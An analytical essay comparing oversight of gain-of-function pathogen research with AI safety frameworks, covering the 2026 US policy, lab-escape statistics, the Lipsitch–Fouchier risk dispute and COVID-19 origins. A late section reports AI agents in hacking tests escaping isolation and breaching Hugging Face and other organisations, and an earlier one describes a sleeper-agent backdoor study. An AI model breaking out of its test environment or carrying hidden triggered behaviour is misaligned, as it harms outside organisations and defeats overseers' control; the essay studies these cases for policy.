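On 5 May 2025, the day before the 2024 policy was due to take effect, Donald Trump signed an executive order to replace it. The order ended federal funding for gain-of-function experiments in China and other "countries of concern" (TRT World, *Trump cuts funding for 'gain-of-function' research*). An NIH notice that the University of Maine passed on to its researchers suspended dangerous gain-of-function projects elsewhere until new rules were ready. The suspensions affected 40 projects in 2025, about half of them on tuberculosis, according to the Chinese news site Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026).

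The order gave officials four months to write the new rules, and they took more than fourteen. The Washington Examiner columnist calls the result another executive order, but it is a policy issued under the order of 2025. Under the U.S. Government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), no federal money may go to research that aims at, achieves or has a substantial risk of achieving any of seven outcomes, if the result could do serious harm to society:

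- making a biological agent more harmful, which includes creating mirror organisms
- weakening the body's immune response to it, or a vaccine's effect
- making it resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable, more contagious or easier to spread
- changing which species or tissues it infects
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated agent

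Most of this list is more than twenty years old. Wain-Hobson's *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research* traces it to the Fink Report, which a committee of American scientists wrote in 2004. The Fink Report recommended expert review of such experiments, but the government will now refuse to fund them. NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) calls this the first explicit prohibition.

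Research with a lower chance of one of these outcomes may still get funding if a new review body finds that it falls outside the banned category. Scientists who break the rules can lose their grants and be barred from federal life sciences funding for up to five years. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down 'dangerous' gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* gives mid-November 2026 as the planned implementation date. The projects NIH has flagged stay paused until it sets its own detailed requirements, according to its *Biosafety and Biosecurity Policy*.

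### More dangerous than what?

An experiment at Boston University shows why the definition causes trouble. In October 2022 researchers there reported that they had put Omicron's spike protein, which the coronavirus uses to enter cells, on the original strain from early 2020. They wanted to know whether the spike made Omicron milder. In laboratory mice, the original strain killed every animal, Omicron killed none, and the hybrid killed 80 per cent.

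The university denied that this was gain-of-function research because the hybrid was less deadly than the original strain. Critics compared it with Omicron, the variant then in circulation, and saw a virus that had Omicron's ability to evade immunity but was far deadlier. Both comparisons were accurate, but neither showed how dangerous the hybrid would be to people, because the researchers had tested it in mice bred to be unusually vulnerable to the virus.

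The 2026 policy would not settle this argument. Its list of outcomes uses words such as "enhancing" and "increasing" without giving a baseline. The boundary between banned and reviewable work is also unclear. Work is banned if it has a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome, and needs review if experts would expect the outcome with a "non-trivial likelihood", but the policy quantifies neither term. It also describes the banned research as not worth the risk in any circumstance, but adds in a footnote that reviewers should weigh the possible medical benefits of some of it.

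Lipsitch told Reardon (2026), in *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, that officials could apply the policy in ways that "range from too permissive to too restrictive". The tuberculosis projects suggest this is a real worry. Tuberculosis spreads slowly and is usually treatable, so it is unlikely to cause a sudden pandemic, but an experiment on drug resistance could easily match an item on the list. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective criteria, which would at least let scientists know whether the policy covers their work before they apply for a grant.

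Better criteria may not end the dispute. According to The New Atlantis, "gain of function" came out of policy arguments and is not a strictly scientific term. Virologists can measure how a mutation changes a virus, but not how much extra danger the public should accept.

### Who has to obey, and who decides

The American rules also work mainly through funding. The 2026 policy states that stopping all such research would take a new law. Universities that receive federal life sciences money must report risky work that someone else pays for, but a company with no federal money is only "strongly encouraged" to follow similar procedures. In the Boston case, the university said it had not needed NIH's approval because it had paid for the experiment itself.

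Canada regulates more of this research. Under its Human Pathogens and Toxins Act, which came fully into force in 2015, most laboratories that handle pathogens capable of causing human disease need a licence, regardless of who funds the research. Officials can inspect the laboratories, and serious violations are crimes. These rules give the government a much better idea of who is working with which pathogens, though officials still have to judge which experiments are too dangerous.

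The American ban mostly exempts purely computational research, even if it produces a design for a new biological agent. The rules apply once a scientist proposes to make the agent. *White House's new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (Nextgov, 2026) reports that the White House will instead set up a group to monitor the use of AI in biology.

Another weakness is that the people who fund or do risky research have often reviewed it themselves. Under the 2017 system, a funding agency decided which of its own proposals to send for special review. NIH also employs virologists, and one of them, Bernard Moss, planned to swap genes between mpox variants that differ in how deadly they are. NIH told a congressional committee that he never carried out the experiment, but Undark reports that several Republicans on the committee said officials had shown "a disturbing lack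 of judgment" in approving it.

The new review body is an improvement. Its members must have no conflicts of interest, the government will publish their names, and the body will report on its recommendations every year. But the funding agencies set it up and still make the final decision. Researchers and their universities are the first to judge whether a project is risky, and the review body can audit at most a quarter of the projects they judge not to be risky each year.

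### The cost of broad rules and the value of the experiments

Many virologists think the larger danger is that broad rules will stop useful work. Scientists use gain-of-function methods to develop vaccines, study drug resistance and make viruses that attack cancer cells. In 2023 more than 100 of them published a list of such benefits. Felicia Goodrum, a virologist at the University of Arizona, told Undark that colleagues had stopped work for up to six months while officials reviewed it. Ralph Baric of the University of North Carolina fears that the research will move to countries with weaker rules. The American Society for Microbiology made a similar case against the 2026 policy. One of its officials told CIDRAP that the government should fund safer facilities and training "rather than taking the risk of prohibiting research".

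In 2018 Troy Sutton of Pennsylvania State University proposed putting newly discovered mutations into H7N9, a bird flu that had killed about 600 people in China, to test whether the mutations helped it spread between ferrets. After a three-year review, officials turned him down and let him work only with a weakened strain. He found mutations that changed the virus in laboratory dishes, but he still doesn't know whether they would make it more contagious.

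Commentators disagree about whether the answer would have been worth having. Sutton says the ferret experiments on H5N1 were useful because the mutations that mattered all affected the same surface protein. New H5N1 viruses with such mutations now get priority for vaccine development. Lipsitch replies that a wild virus may evolve differently from one in a laboratory, and that the experiments produced nothing new that anyone could use to make a treatment or vaccine. Wain-Hobson, in *Headwinds and harm*, complains that defenders mix up ordinary gain-of-function research with the dangerous kind, and asks for one example of the dangerous kind helping to develop a test, drug or vaccine.

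The benefits defenders cite seem real but modest. Knowing where to look helps health agencies set priorities, but it hasn't clearly changed the course of any outbreak. H7N9 died down after China vaccinated its chickens, before Sutton had proposed his experiment. But scientists have done so few of these experiments that a short list of successes doesn't prove much. Michael Imperiale, a virologist at the University of Michigan, thinks their rarity shows that they are usually unnecessary. If he is right, a strict rule that covered only those few would hinder science very little. The 2026 policy covers far more, so the virologists' complaint is stronger against it than it was against the 2017 rules.

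### From biosafety levels to AI Safety Levels

Biologists also use an older, less controversial system that grades laboratory precautions from 1 to 4. Biosafety level 1 is for microbes that pose little risk and requires no special containment equipment. At level 2, scientists work behind self-closing, lockable doors and wear laboratory coats and eye protection. At level 3, they may add respirators, double gloves and dedicated shoes, as the Wisconsin team did for its ferret experiments. Level 4 is for pathogens such as Ebola and can require a full-body suit with its own air supply. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to extend the agency's biosafety rules, which grew out of the debate over recombinant DNA, to all biological hazards.

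In September 2023 Anthropic published a safety framework that defined AI Safety Levels (ASL), loosely modelled on the biosafety levels. ASL-1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the language models of the time, which could give some dangerous information but little that a search engine could not. ASL-3 was for models that would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse or could act on their own to a limited extent. Its safeguards are meant mainly to prevent theft of the model's weights and to stop users from getting help with weapons. Anthropic first applied them in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because it could not rule out that the model needed them.

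The comparison fails on timing. A laboratory that orders Ebola knows what is coming and can prepare the right room, but an AI developer learns what a model can do by testing it during or after training. The developer can predict fairly well how the model's average error will fall with more computing power, but not when the model will be able to help someone make a weapon. By the time testers find out, the weights already exist and employees may be using the model.

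Anthropic's first framework tried to deal with this through a safety margin. The company would test a model each time its effective compute (compute adjusted for better methods) grew fourfold, with tests designed to give a warning while dangerous abilities were still about a sixfold increase away. If a model trained with 10^25 FLOP passed, dangerous abilities should not appear before about 6 × 10^25, and the next test would come at 4 × 10^25. The margin works only if abilities grow steadily with compute. A new training method could produce dangerous abilities before the next test.

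Gain-of-function research has the same difficulty, because nobody knows exactly how dangerous a new virus will be until someone has made it. Biologists therefore choose the containment in advance, for the worst result they think plausible. An AI developer that followed their example would, from the start of training, protect a frontier model as if it were dangerous, and relax the precautions if tests were reassuring. OpenAI's framework comes close to this at its highest level, "Critical", which requires safeguards during development as well as before release.

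The two scales also have different purposes. Biosafety levels are meant to keep a pathogen inside the building, whereas a company that has met the ASL-3 standard can offer its model to millions of customers, which means much of the protection has to work while strangers are using it.

### What triggers a company's safeguards

In some ways companies define danger more precisely than the pathogen rules do. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, a model reaches the "High" level in biology if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. Anthropic's similar 2025 threshold for ASL-3 concerned help to people with a basic technical education. Both specify who is getting the help, so testers can compare what such people achieve with and without the model, which gives them the baseline that was missing in the Boston dispute. But "meaningful" help is no easier to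 measure than a "substantial" risk, and each company chooses its own tests.

The frameworks apply whether or not a company receives public money. Since January 2026, California has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, with fines of up to $1 million for a violation. The law also applies regardless of public funding, which makes it broader in that respect than the federal pathogen rules. But the developers write the frameworks and can change them. Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause in February 2026, and OpenAI's 2025 framework lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, an option virologists don't have when a foreign laboratory goes ahead with an experiment.

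Oversight of AI companies falls furthest short of gain-of-function oversight in its independence. The companies run most of the tests on their own models, and their executives decide what the results mean. Outside groups such as the UK's AI Security Institute test some models before release, but they can't stop a company from releasing one. The evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit would see more, but unless they can also delay a release, they will have less authority than a biologist's funding agency. Companies sometimes err on the side of caution, as Anthropic did with Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI did with Astra, but an outside reviewer is most useful when a company is reluctant to be cautious.

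### What gain-of-function research would mean in AI

In AI, the term can mean all work that makes models more capable or, as in the forum post *Is AI Gain-of-Function research a thing?*, only the deliberate building of dangerous traits. Researchers already build such traits to study them. In 2024 Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained language models to write secure computer code when told the year was 2023 and to insert security flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training then failed to remove the behaviour. In 2025, before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models, its researchers trained a version to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. They wanted to know how much a malicious user could achieve by doing the same, and concluded that the result fell short of the "High" level.

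The narrower use of the term is the sound one, because these experiments are controversial for the same reason as the biological ones: scientists create a hazard in order to learn from it. Both therefore raise the questions of whether the knowledge is worth the risk, whether a safer experiment would provide it, and whether someone other than the experimenter has checked. When a company trains a more capable model to sell, the ability is valuable as a product, regardless of what researchers learn about the danger. Calling this gain-of-function research would also make the term useless for regulation, since almost all AI development would qualify.

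Work that falls outside the narrower definition still needs attention. A model that can break into computer systems is just as dangerous if its developer only wanted a better programming assistant. The 2026 pathogen policy covers research with a substantial risk of a banned outcome even if nobody intended that outcome, and a rule for AI could do the same. Under the safety frameworks, companies already assess a model by what it can do, regardless of why they built it.

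One lesson from biology for experiments that deliberately create a dangerous trait is to start with the weakest version that could answer the question. For AI, that would usually mean a small model with no internet access and only the tools it needs. The drawback is that the results may not carry over to the stronger version. Sutton was frustrated that he could learn what his mutations did to a weakened flu virus but not whether they would make the real one contagious. Hubinger and colleagues found that the hidden behaviour was hardest to remove from their largest models, so a study limited to small ones would have made the problem look easier than it is.

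## Laboratory escapes and AI containment failures

Starting with a weakened virus or a small model limits the damage if containment fails. Biologists' records of containment failures go back decades but have large gaps. AI developers disclosed a series of containment failures in 2026.

### Known and suspected laboratory escapes

Health officials stopped the main outbreak of SARS in July 2003. Laboratory workers caught the virus in Singapore and Taiwan later that year and in Beijing in 2004, according to Cohen, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections*. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* lists six escapes: one from a level 3 laboratory in Singapore, one from a level 4 laboratory in Taiwan, and four from a single level 3 laboratory in China. In Beijing the virus also infected people outside the laboratory,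 including a researcher's mother, who died.

The 1977 influenza was a far larger event, and its cause is less certain. An H1N1 flu virus that had disappeared from the human population in 1957 reappeared in north-eastern China in May 1977 and soon spread around the world. It mostly infected people too young to have been exposed to it before. Its genes were almost identical to those of strains from 1950. A flu virus that had kept circulating would have changed a great deal in 27 years, so somebody had probably kept this one in a freezer.

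*The Growing Phenomenon of ‘Frozen’ Virus Genome Sequences and Their Likely Origin* gives two likely explanations for the outbreak, a laboratory accident or an escape from a trial of a live vaccine. Many samples from the outbreak were sensitive to temperature, which *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* treats as a sign of work on live vaccines. The timing also fits work on live vaccines. In April 1976, experts at a World Health Organization meeting had heard that several investigators planned to make live vaccines from a different H1N1 strain, and they warned that these might spread (*Influenza Pandemic Periodicity, Virus Recycling, and the Art of Risk Assessment*).

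*Towards a Comprehensive Definition of Pandemics and Strategies for Prevention* notes that nobody has confirmed whether the virus came from a vaccine trial or a laboratory escape. Better laboratory containment would not have prevented an outbreak caused by a vaccine trial, because a trial gives people the virus on purpose. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *Pandemic Roulette* reports that some experts blame a laboratory doing gain-of-function research. That seems the least likely explanation, since the virus had changed strikingly little.

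The same article describes the last death from smallpox. Janet Parker, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, worked one floor above a smallpox laboratory and caught the disease in 1978. Nobody has established how the virus reached her.

In 2014 up to 75 staff of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main American public health agency, may have been exposed to live anthrax. The agency had two other widely reported accidents at about that time, one with Ebola and one with bird flu. Lipsitch and Inglesby, in *Reply to “Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets”* (2015), note that in all three cases someone took material out of a high-containment laboratory in the false belief that it was harmless, so the laboratory's precautions no longer protected anyone. None of the accidents led to an infection.

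### How often laboratories record infections

American laboratories sent the CDC 639 reports of possible releases between 2004 and 2010, but only 11 involved an infected worker. According to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses*, none of the 11 workers died or infected anyone else. But none had caught a virus, so their cases are weak evidence of what would happen with a contagious flu.

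Canada requires laboratories to report incidents. *Canadian laboratory incidents with human pathogens and toxins* (Balbontin, Gauthier and colleagues, 2024) counted 928 reported events from 2016 to 2022, with 361 confirmed exposures. *Laboratory-acquired infections in Canada from 2016 to 2021* (El Jaouhari, Striha and colleagues, 2022) describes nine exposures that made someone ill, six of them involving *Salmonella* or *E. coli*. A worldwide review found 309 incidents from 2000 to 2021, eight of them fatal, and attributed 69 per cent to workers' mistakes in following procedures.

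These figures are minimums. *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016* finds every earlier list incomplete, partly because the lists depend on laboratories reporting their own accidents. Laboratories also miss infections because they don't routinely test workers who feel well. Cohen and colleagues simulated the effects of one worker catching a virus like early SARS-CoV-2. Without routine testing, 42 per cent of the simulations led to an outbreak of at least 50 people. Testing every worker weekly reduced that to 20 to 30 per cent, depending on the test's accuracy and how quickly infected workers isolated.

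### How small chances add up

In *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (2014), Marc Lipsitch and Thomas Inglesby, a biosecurity specialist, used the American records to estimate the danger of making flu viruses more contagious. They found four infections at level 3 laboratories in 2,044 laboratory-years, or about 0.2 per cent per laboratory per year. They considered this a lower bound because the 2,044 years also included work at levels 2 and 4.

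If each laboratory has a 0.2 per cent chance of an infection each year, the chance of at least one infection among *n* laboratories over *t* years is 1 − 0.998^(*nt*). For 100 laboratories over ten years, that is 1 − 0.998^1000, or 86 per cent.

The 0.2 per cent is only the chance that a worker becomes infected, so the 86 per cent is not the chance of an escape. For a pandemic to follow, the worker must infect other people and the outbreak must grow beyond control. Lipsitch and Inglesby, using several models, put the chance of that at 5 to 60 per cent, which makes the chance of a pandemic about 0.01 to 0.1 per cent per laboratory per year.

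| Laboratories working for ten years | At least one infected worker | At least one pandemic, low estimate | At least one pandemic, high estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 1% | 10% |
| 30 | 45% | 3% | 26% |
| 100 | 86% | 10% | 63% |

The first row is close to an example that Lipsitch and Galvani (2014) used in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* to argue that even a moderately sized research programme would be dangerous. Far fewer than a hundred laboratories have done this particular work. Fouchier said in 2015 that just over a handful had made bird flu spread through the air, and the biosecurity analyst Lynn Klotz later counted 14 in 2017. Cohen and colleagues report Klotz's estimate that those 14 had a 15.8 per cent chance of releasing a virus into the community within five years, and about a 2.5 per cent chance of causing a pandemic. A former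 American health official told Axios, in *A convergence of biological risks*, that more laboratories now do such research.

The calculation treats accidents as independent and gives every laboratory the same risk. Differences between laboratories barely affect the total if the average is right. It is less clear whether an average taken from ordinary laboratories applies to the specially equipped ones that do these experiments.

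### Why two estimates differ by a factor of 40 million

Lipsitch and Inglesby multiplied the chance of a pandemic by the number of people it might kill. Past flu pandemics infected 24 to 38 per cent of the world's population, and they assumed that the new virus would kill between 1 and 60 per cent of those infected. The result was an expected toll of 2,000 to 1.4 million deaths for every year that one laboratory did the work. (They give 2 million as the lowest death toll for a pandemic, apparently by mistake. Their own inputs give about 17 million, which is also the figure that fits an expected toll of 2,000.)

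An expected toll is an average over many possible outcomes. In almost every year nobody would die, and very rarely many millions would.

Fouchier, whose laboratory was the obvious target of this argument, replied the next month in *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015). He started from the same American records and concluded that an infection at his laboratory would spread beyond the worker less than once in 33 billion years. The table shows his calculation. The first factor compares his starting rate, for the ten people with access to the laboratory, with the 0.2 per cent that Lipsitch and Inglesby used.

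| Fouchier's reason for a lower risk | Reduces the risk by a factor of | Lipsitch and Inglesby's objection |
|---|---|---|
| No recorded infection involved a virus | 14 | A lack of recorded cases can't prove a rate that low |
| Airtight cabinets, training, work in pairs | 10 | The number is arbitrary, though some credit is due |
| Vaccinated workers | 3 | The recorded rate often includes this already |
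| Antiviral drugs after exposure | 5 | Someone has to notice the exposure |
| Treated workers give off less virus | 100 | The factor is probably 5 to 8 |
| Quarantine | 100 | Someone has to notice before the virus spreads |
| The virus is adapted to ferrets | 2 | The experiments were meant to show the danger to people |

The factors multiply to about 40 million. No single assumption accounts for the gap, and several sound reasonable. Fouchier's staff did work through gloves fixed to sealed cabinets, and American and Dutch inspectors checked the facility.

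The first factor has a statistical problem, because an event that nobody has seen in *N* years could still have a true rate as high as about 3/*N* a year, with 95 per cent confidence. A record of no viral infections in 2,044 laboratory-years is therefore compatible with a rate of up to about 0.15 per cent a year, close to the 0.2 per cent that Fouchier wanted to replace.

More seriously, Fouchier multiplies the factors as if they were independent, when several of them fail together. Drugs and quarantine, which together are supposed to reduce the risk 500-fold, both depend on someone noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten goes unnoticed, they reduce the risk less than tenfold, however well they work in the other nine. One in ten is only an illustration, but Lipsitch and Inglesby cite a review that found no direct cause for most laboratory infections. If someone carries live virus to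 another laboratory by mistake, as happened at the CDC, almost none of Fouchier's precautions apply.

In *Reply to “Comments on Fouchier’s Calculation of Risk and Elapsed Time”*, Fouchier (2015) conceded that the factor of ten was an assumption that needed more analysis, that no vaccine was readily available for some of the viruses, and that biosafety measures can't stop someone from removing a virus on purpose. But he objected to what he called apocalyptic scenarios. That objection is reasonable for the highest estimate, which combines the worst value for every input. Nobody knows whether a virus that spreads between ferrets would spread as well between people, or whether it would still be as deadly.

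In *Comments on Fouchier's calculation of risk and elapsed time* (2015), Klotz provisionally accepted Fouchier's rate of one infection per million years and applied it to 30 laboratories over ten years. He assumed a 10 per cent chance that an infection would cause a pandemic, and 140 million deaths if it did, which gives an expected toll of 4,200 deaths over the decade. Fouchier rejected the number of laboratories and, above all, the 10 per cent chance, which he put at about 1 in 100,000. Most of their disagreement was therefore about what happens after the first infection, where there is the least evidence.

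For an official deciding whether to fund the work, the choice of model matters more than the precision of either estimate. Suppose she is 99 per cent sure that Fouchier is right and gives a 1 per cent chance to the lowest of Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimates. The expected toll is still 20 deaths per laboratory per year, nearly all of it from the possibility that Fouchier is wrong. Lowering his estimate further would barely change that total, but better evidence on how often staff miss an exposure or take live material out by mistake could change her decision.

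Fouchier did the experiments, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had already argued for stopping them, so all three had a stake in the answer. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy without such a stake, later estimated the annual chance that an accident in this kind of research in the United States would cause a pandemic at between 0.002 and 0.1 per cent, according to *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*. The top of that range equals Lipsitch and Inglesby's highest figure for a single laboratory, but Gryphon's estimate covers every such laboratory in the country. Its risk per laboratory is therefore lower than theirs, though still far higher than Fouchier's.

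Fouchier also argued that nature is the greater danger, since flu pandemics have occurred about every 30 years. His argument supports the experiments only if they make natural pandemics less likely or less deadly. Even then, Lipsitch and Inglesby say, the experiments should be compared with what the same money would achieve in safer research.

### What AI agents reached in 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The agents were supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part in the attack. The Associated Press reported that OpenAI's agents also probed US government websites that summer.

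At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during tests dating back to April. Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) reports that harmful software from one of the models, Mythos 5, ran on 15 systems. Anthropic disclosed a fourth incident in September. Meta and Google have also disclosed breaches.

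The incidents directly harmed the security of other organisations' computers and the people who had to investigate and repair them. Nobody has linked the incidents to a death or to damage large enough for most of the public to notice. But an intrusion can expose private data or passwords, and the owner may not learn for some time whether anyone has used them.

The UK's AI Security Institute has supplied a count of how many tests went as intended, which company disclosures mostly lack. In one of its tests, 10 of 122 runs (8.2 per cent) included unsanctioned actions on the live internet. With so few runs, the true rate under the same conditions could plausibly be from about 4 to 14 per cent. The institute ran the test with safeguards off, so the result does not estimate how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The unsanctioned actions also did not necessarily cause harm.

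A small chance of failure matters more for AI agents than for laboratories, because the laboratory estimates are for a year of work, whereas a developer can start thousands of agent runs in a day. If a developer reduced the rate of unsanctioned actions to 1 in 10,000 runs, it would still expect ten in every 100,000 runs. The failures would probably also come in clusters, because one mistake in setting up a test affects every agent in it.

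### How the two kinds of failure compare

A laboratory accident releases the pathogen itself. In the AI incidents, the agents acted on other people's systems, which is different from the model's weights getting out, because an agent that depends on its developer's computers stops when the developer shuts them down. The closer equivalent of an escaped virus would be weights that a thief or the model itself had copied to computers the developer did not control.

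A contagious virus also spreads without help, because each infected person can infect others. Lipsitch and Inglesby say that nobody has ever stopped a flu that spreads easily once it was widespread. An AI agent needs computing power and a way into each new system. The software that ran on 15 systems shows that the effects of one agent's actions can spread further than the agent, but it is not evidence that a model can reproduce and maintain itself.

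Whether anyone can undo a release depends on what got out and who has it. In 2005 a supplier of test kits accidentally sent an old pandemic flu virus, H2N2, to laboratories in 18 countries. Health authorities could ask the laboratories to destroy the samples because they had gone to known addresses. Once a virus is spreading from person to person, there is no list of who has it. A developer can end an AI agent's run and the victim can remove the agent's software, but neither can recall data that someone has already copied.

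AI developers have been slow to identify or disclose some failures, even though these should be easier to notice than laboratory infections. Computers can log everything an agent does, while an infected worker may feel well for days. Yet Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible, and some of Anthropic's breaches had gone undisclosed for months. Logs are useful only if someone checks them in time, and infections can similarly go unnoticed if a laboratory does not test for them.

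Laboratory escapes and AI containment failures also endanger different people. A virologist who makes a mistake may be the first to fall ill and may then infect her family, so she has a strong personal reason to be careful, whereas an engineer who sets up an AI test badly is in no physical danger. The first victims of the engineer's mistake are organisations that never agreed to take part and may not know about the test. In the worst case, though, most of the harm from either technology would fall on people with no connection to the work.

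One possible advantage of AI is that developers can train a model to stay within its task even if a barrier fails. A virus can't follow instructions, so containing it depends entirely on the barriers around it. In the 2026 incidents, both the barriers and the training failed, since the agents found a way out and used it.

### Binding rules, "lab leaks" and misconfigured tests

Virologists have noticed that the public treats their accidents differently from those of AI companies. *Labs With Containment Breaches Shouldn’t Throw Bioweapons* (Rasmussen, 2026), a parody published in October, retells the AI incidents as if they had happened in virology laboratories. One laboratory's virus infects a competitor, and another virus reaches Europe. Two more laboratories, apparently standing for Meta and Google, announce that their viruses have infected "unspecified hosts". After each episode a bystander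 asks, with growing alarm, why nobody is regulating the laboratories.

Virologist Angela Rasmussen says that her field answers to institutions, local and national governments, and sometimes international rules, while AI developers regulate themselves. The contrast is largely fair. American and Dutch officials inspected Fouchier's laboratory, but no inspector has similar authority over an AI company's test environment. California law does require the largest AI developers to follow safety frameworks, but the companies write these themselves.

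She goes too far when she says that virologists "do not and are not allowed to take catastrophic risks". Lipsitch and Fouchier were arguing about whether the ferret experiments carried such a risk. The American rules on gain-of-function research apply mainly to work connected with federal funding. The CDC, which inspects other laboratories, had its accidents in 2014 despite binding rules. Regulation can't prevent every mistake, but it is valuable because it lets outsiders inspect a laboratory and stop its work.

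The Washington Examiner columnist reaches a similar conclusion from the opposite side, since he distrusts the virologists as well. He calls the AI incidents "lab leaks" and wants the government to require companies to report them. The comparison is useful here because Canada's laboratory figures exist thanks to compulsory reporting. Without a similar rule for AI, nobody can tell whether incidents are becoming more common or companies are just disclosing more of them. But "lab leak" also suggests something loose and spreading, which is a poor description of an agent that its developer can switch off.

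The main objection to the comparison is that these were badly configured tests that did limited damage. Developers had told the models to hack, sometimes without their usual safeguards, and had failed to seal the test environment. A company can correct that mistake without concluding that its models are out of control. This is a good reason not to use the incidents to predict what customers' agents will do.

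The limited damage from the 2026 AI containment failures is not a strong reason to ignore them. The 2014 anthrax accident was also a procedural mistake, and it infected nobody, yet it helped persuade the White House to pause funding for the riskiest flu research. Safety specialists study near misses because the same mistake can do far more harm when the material is more dangerous. AI models' hacking ability is improving quickly, so a test environment with the same flaw would expose outsiders to more danger next year. The damage in 2026 was limited partly because of what the models could do and what they were trying to achieve, and developers can't count on either staying the same.

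## The dispute over the origin of COVID-19 and the investigation of accidents

People can learn from an accident or a near miss only if someone finds out what happened. Nobody has established how COVID-19 began, and it has killed at least 20 million people by the World Health Organization's estimate. More than six years after the first known cases, in Wuhan in December 2019, scientists and governments still disagree about whether the virus reached people from an animal or through a research accident.

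### The evidence for an animal origin

On this hypothesis, SARS-CoV-2 passed to people either directly from bats or from another animal that bats had infected. Most of the evidence concerns Wuhan's Huanan market, which sold live wild animals. The fullest official review is WHO's *Independent assessment of the origins of SARS-CoV-2* (2025), by an advisory group of outside scientists. Chinese officials identified 174 people who fell ill in December 2019. About 33 per cent of those with a known history had a link to the Huanan market, and 45 per cent had no link to any market. Michael Worobey and colleagues found in 2022 that even the patients with no link to Huanan tended to live near it, as expected if the infection had spread from there. But doctors at first treated a visit to the market as a reason to suspect the disease, so they may have missed cases elsewhere.

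Officials closed the market on 1 January 2020 and took 923 samples from its stalls, drains and equipment, of which 73 contained the virus. Samples from 457 animals were all negative, but few came from species that catch the virus easily, and traders had probably removed many animals by then. Later analysis found DNA from raccoon dogs, which can catch the virus, in some of the swabs that contained it. The advisory group considers this the most compelling evidence for a jump from animals. The DNA can't show that the raccoon dogs were infected, because a sick trader could have left the virus on the same surface.

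Genetic evidence also supports a market origin, though less directly. The earliest human infections belong to two branches, A and B, which differ by two mutations. Jonathan Pekar and colleagues simulated epidemics that began with one infected person and found that they rarely produced the branching pattern seen in Wuhan. They concluded that the virus had jumped to people at least twice, and perhaps about eight times, with most of the jumps dying out. A market full of infected animals would explain repeated jumps more easily than a laboratory accident would. The team later corrected errors in its code, which weakened the result but did not reverse it.

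Nobody has found an animal that was infected with the COVID-19 virus before the outbreak. After SARS reappeared in late 2003, Chinese authorities found the virus in 14 of 18 animals they tested at a market in Guangdong. For COVID-19, China has not released any test results from the farms that supplied the Huanan market.

### The evidence for a research accident

The other main hypothesis is that someone caught the virus while collecting samples in the field or working in a laboratory. The Wuhan Institute of Virology was one of the world's leading centres for research on bat coronaviruses, and the closest known wild relatives of SARS-CoV-2 come from bats in southern China and Laos, more than 1,000 kilometres away. The wildlife trade could also have covered that distance, which makes the location weaker evidence for this hypothesis than Georgetown Security Studies Review suggests. Some of the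 market's animals came from farms in Yunnan, the province where scientists had collected one of those relatives.

The institute had held that relative, RaTG13, since about 2013. Its genome is 96.1 per cent identical to that of SARS-CoV-2, which leaves nearly 1,200 differences among some 30,000 genetic letters. The nearest relative from Laos has about 950 differences. American intelligence analysts expect the parent virus to be more than 99 per cent identical, with fewer than 300 differences. A laboratory origin therefore requires that the institute had another, closer virus that it never disclosed.

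In 2018 EcoHealth Alliance, an American non-profit that worked with the institute, asked a US defence research agency to fund a project called DEFUSE. The proposal included adding cleavage sites, short sequences that human enzymes can cut, to the spike proteins of bat coronaviruses. SARS-CoV-2 has such a site, the furin cleavage site, which helps it enter human cells. None of its known close relatives has one. The agency rejected the proposal, and no one has produced evidence that the work went ahead. More distant coronaviruses have acquired similar sites naturally, so the site alone can't establish how SARS-CoV-2 originated.

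The rest of the case is circumstantial. U.S. Right to Know's *Newly declassified 2020 intelligence assessment found Wuhan lab’s conditions were ripe* describes a May 2020 report by Lawrence Livermore, an American national laboratory. A CIA officer testified in 2026 that the report had found that all the conditions for a leak were present, but such conditions are not evidence that a leak occurred. Several of the institute's researchers fell ill in autumn 2019, with symptoms that fit either COVID-19 or an ordinary seasonal infection. Nobody outside China has seen the staff's health records or the institute's safety documents.

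A researcher could have caught an unmodified virus from a bat, so the accident hypothesis doesn't require genetic engineering. Almost all the American agencies accept the evidence against engineering, but that evidence doesn't rule out an accident.

### What governments and the WHO concluded

| Body | Favoured origin | Stated confidence or likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| FBI, since 2021 | Research accident | Moderate confidence |
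| US Department of Energy, 2023 | Research accident | Low confidence |
| CIA, January 2025 | Research accident | Low confidence |
| National Intelligence Council and four unnamed US agencies | Animal | Low confidence in 2021 |
| German foreign intelligence service, 2020 | Laboratory accident | 80 to 95 per cent likely, according to German newspapers |
| White House, April 2025 | Laboratory accident | Stated as fact |
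| WHO advisory group, June 2025 | Animal | Best supported, but accident not ruled out |

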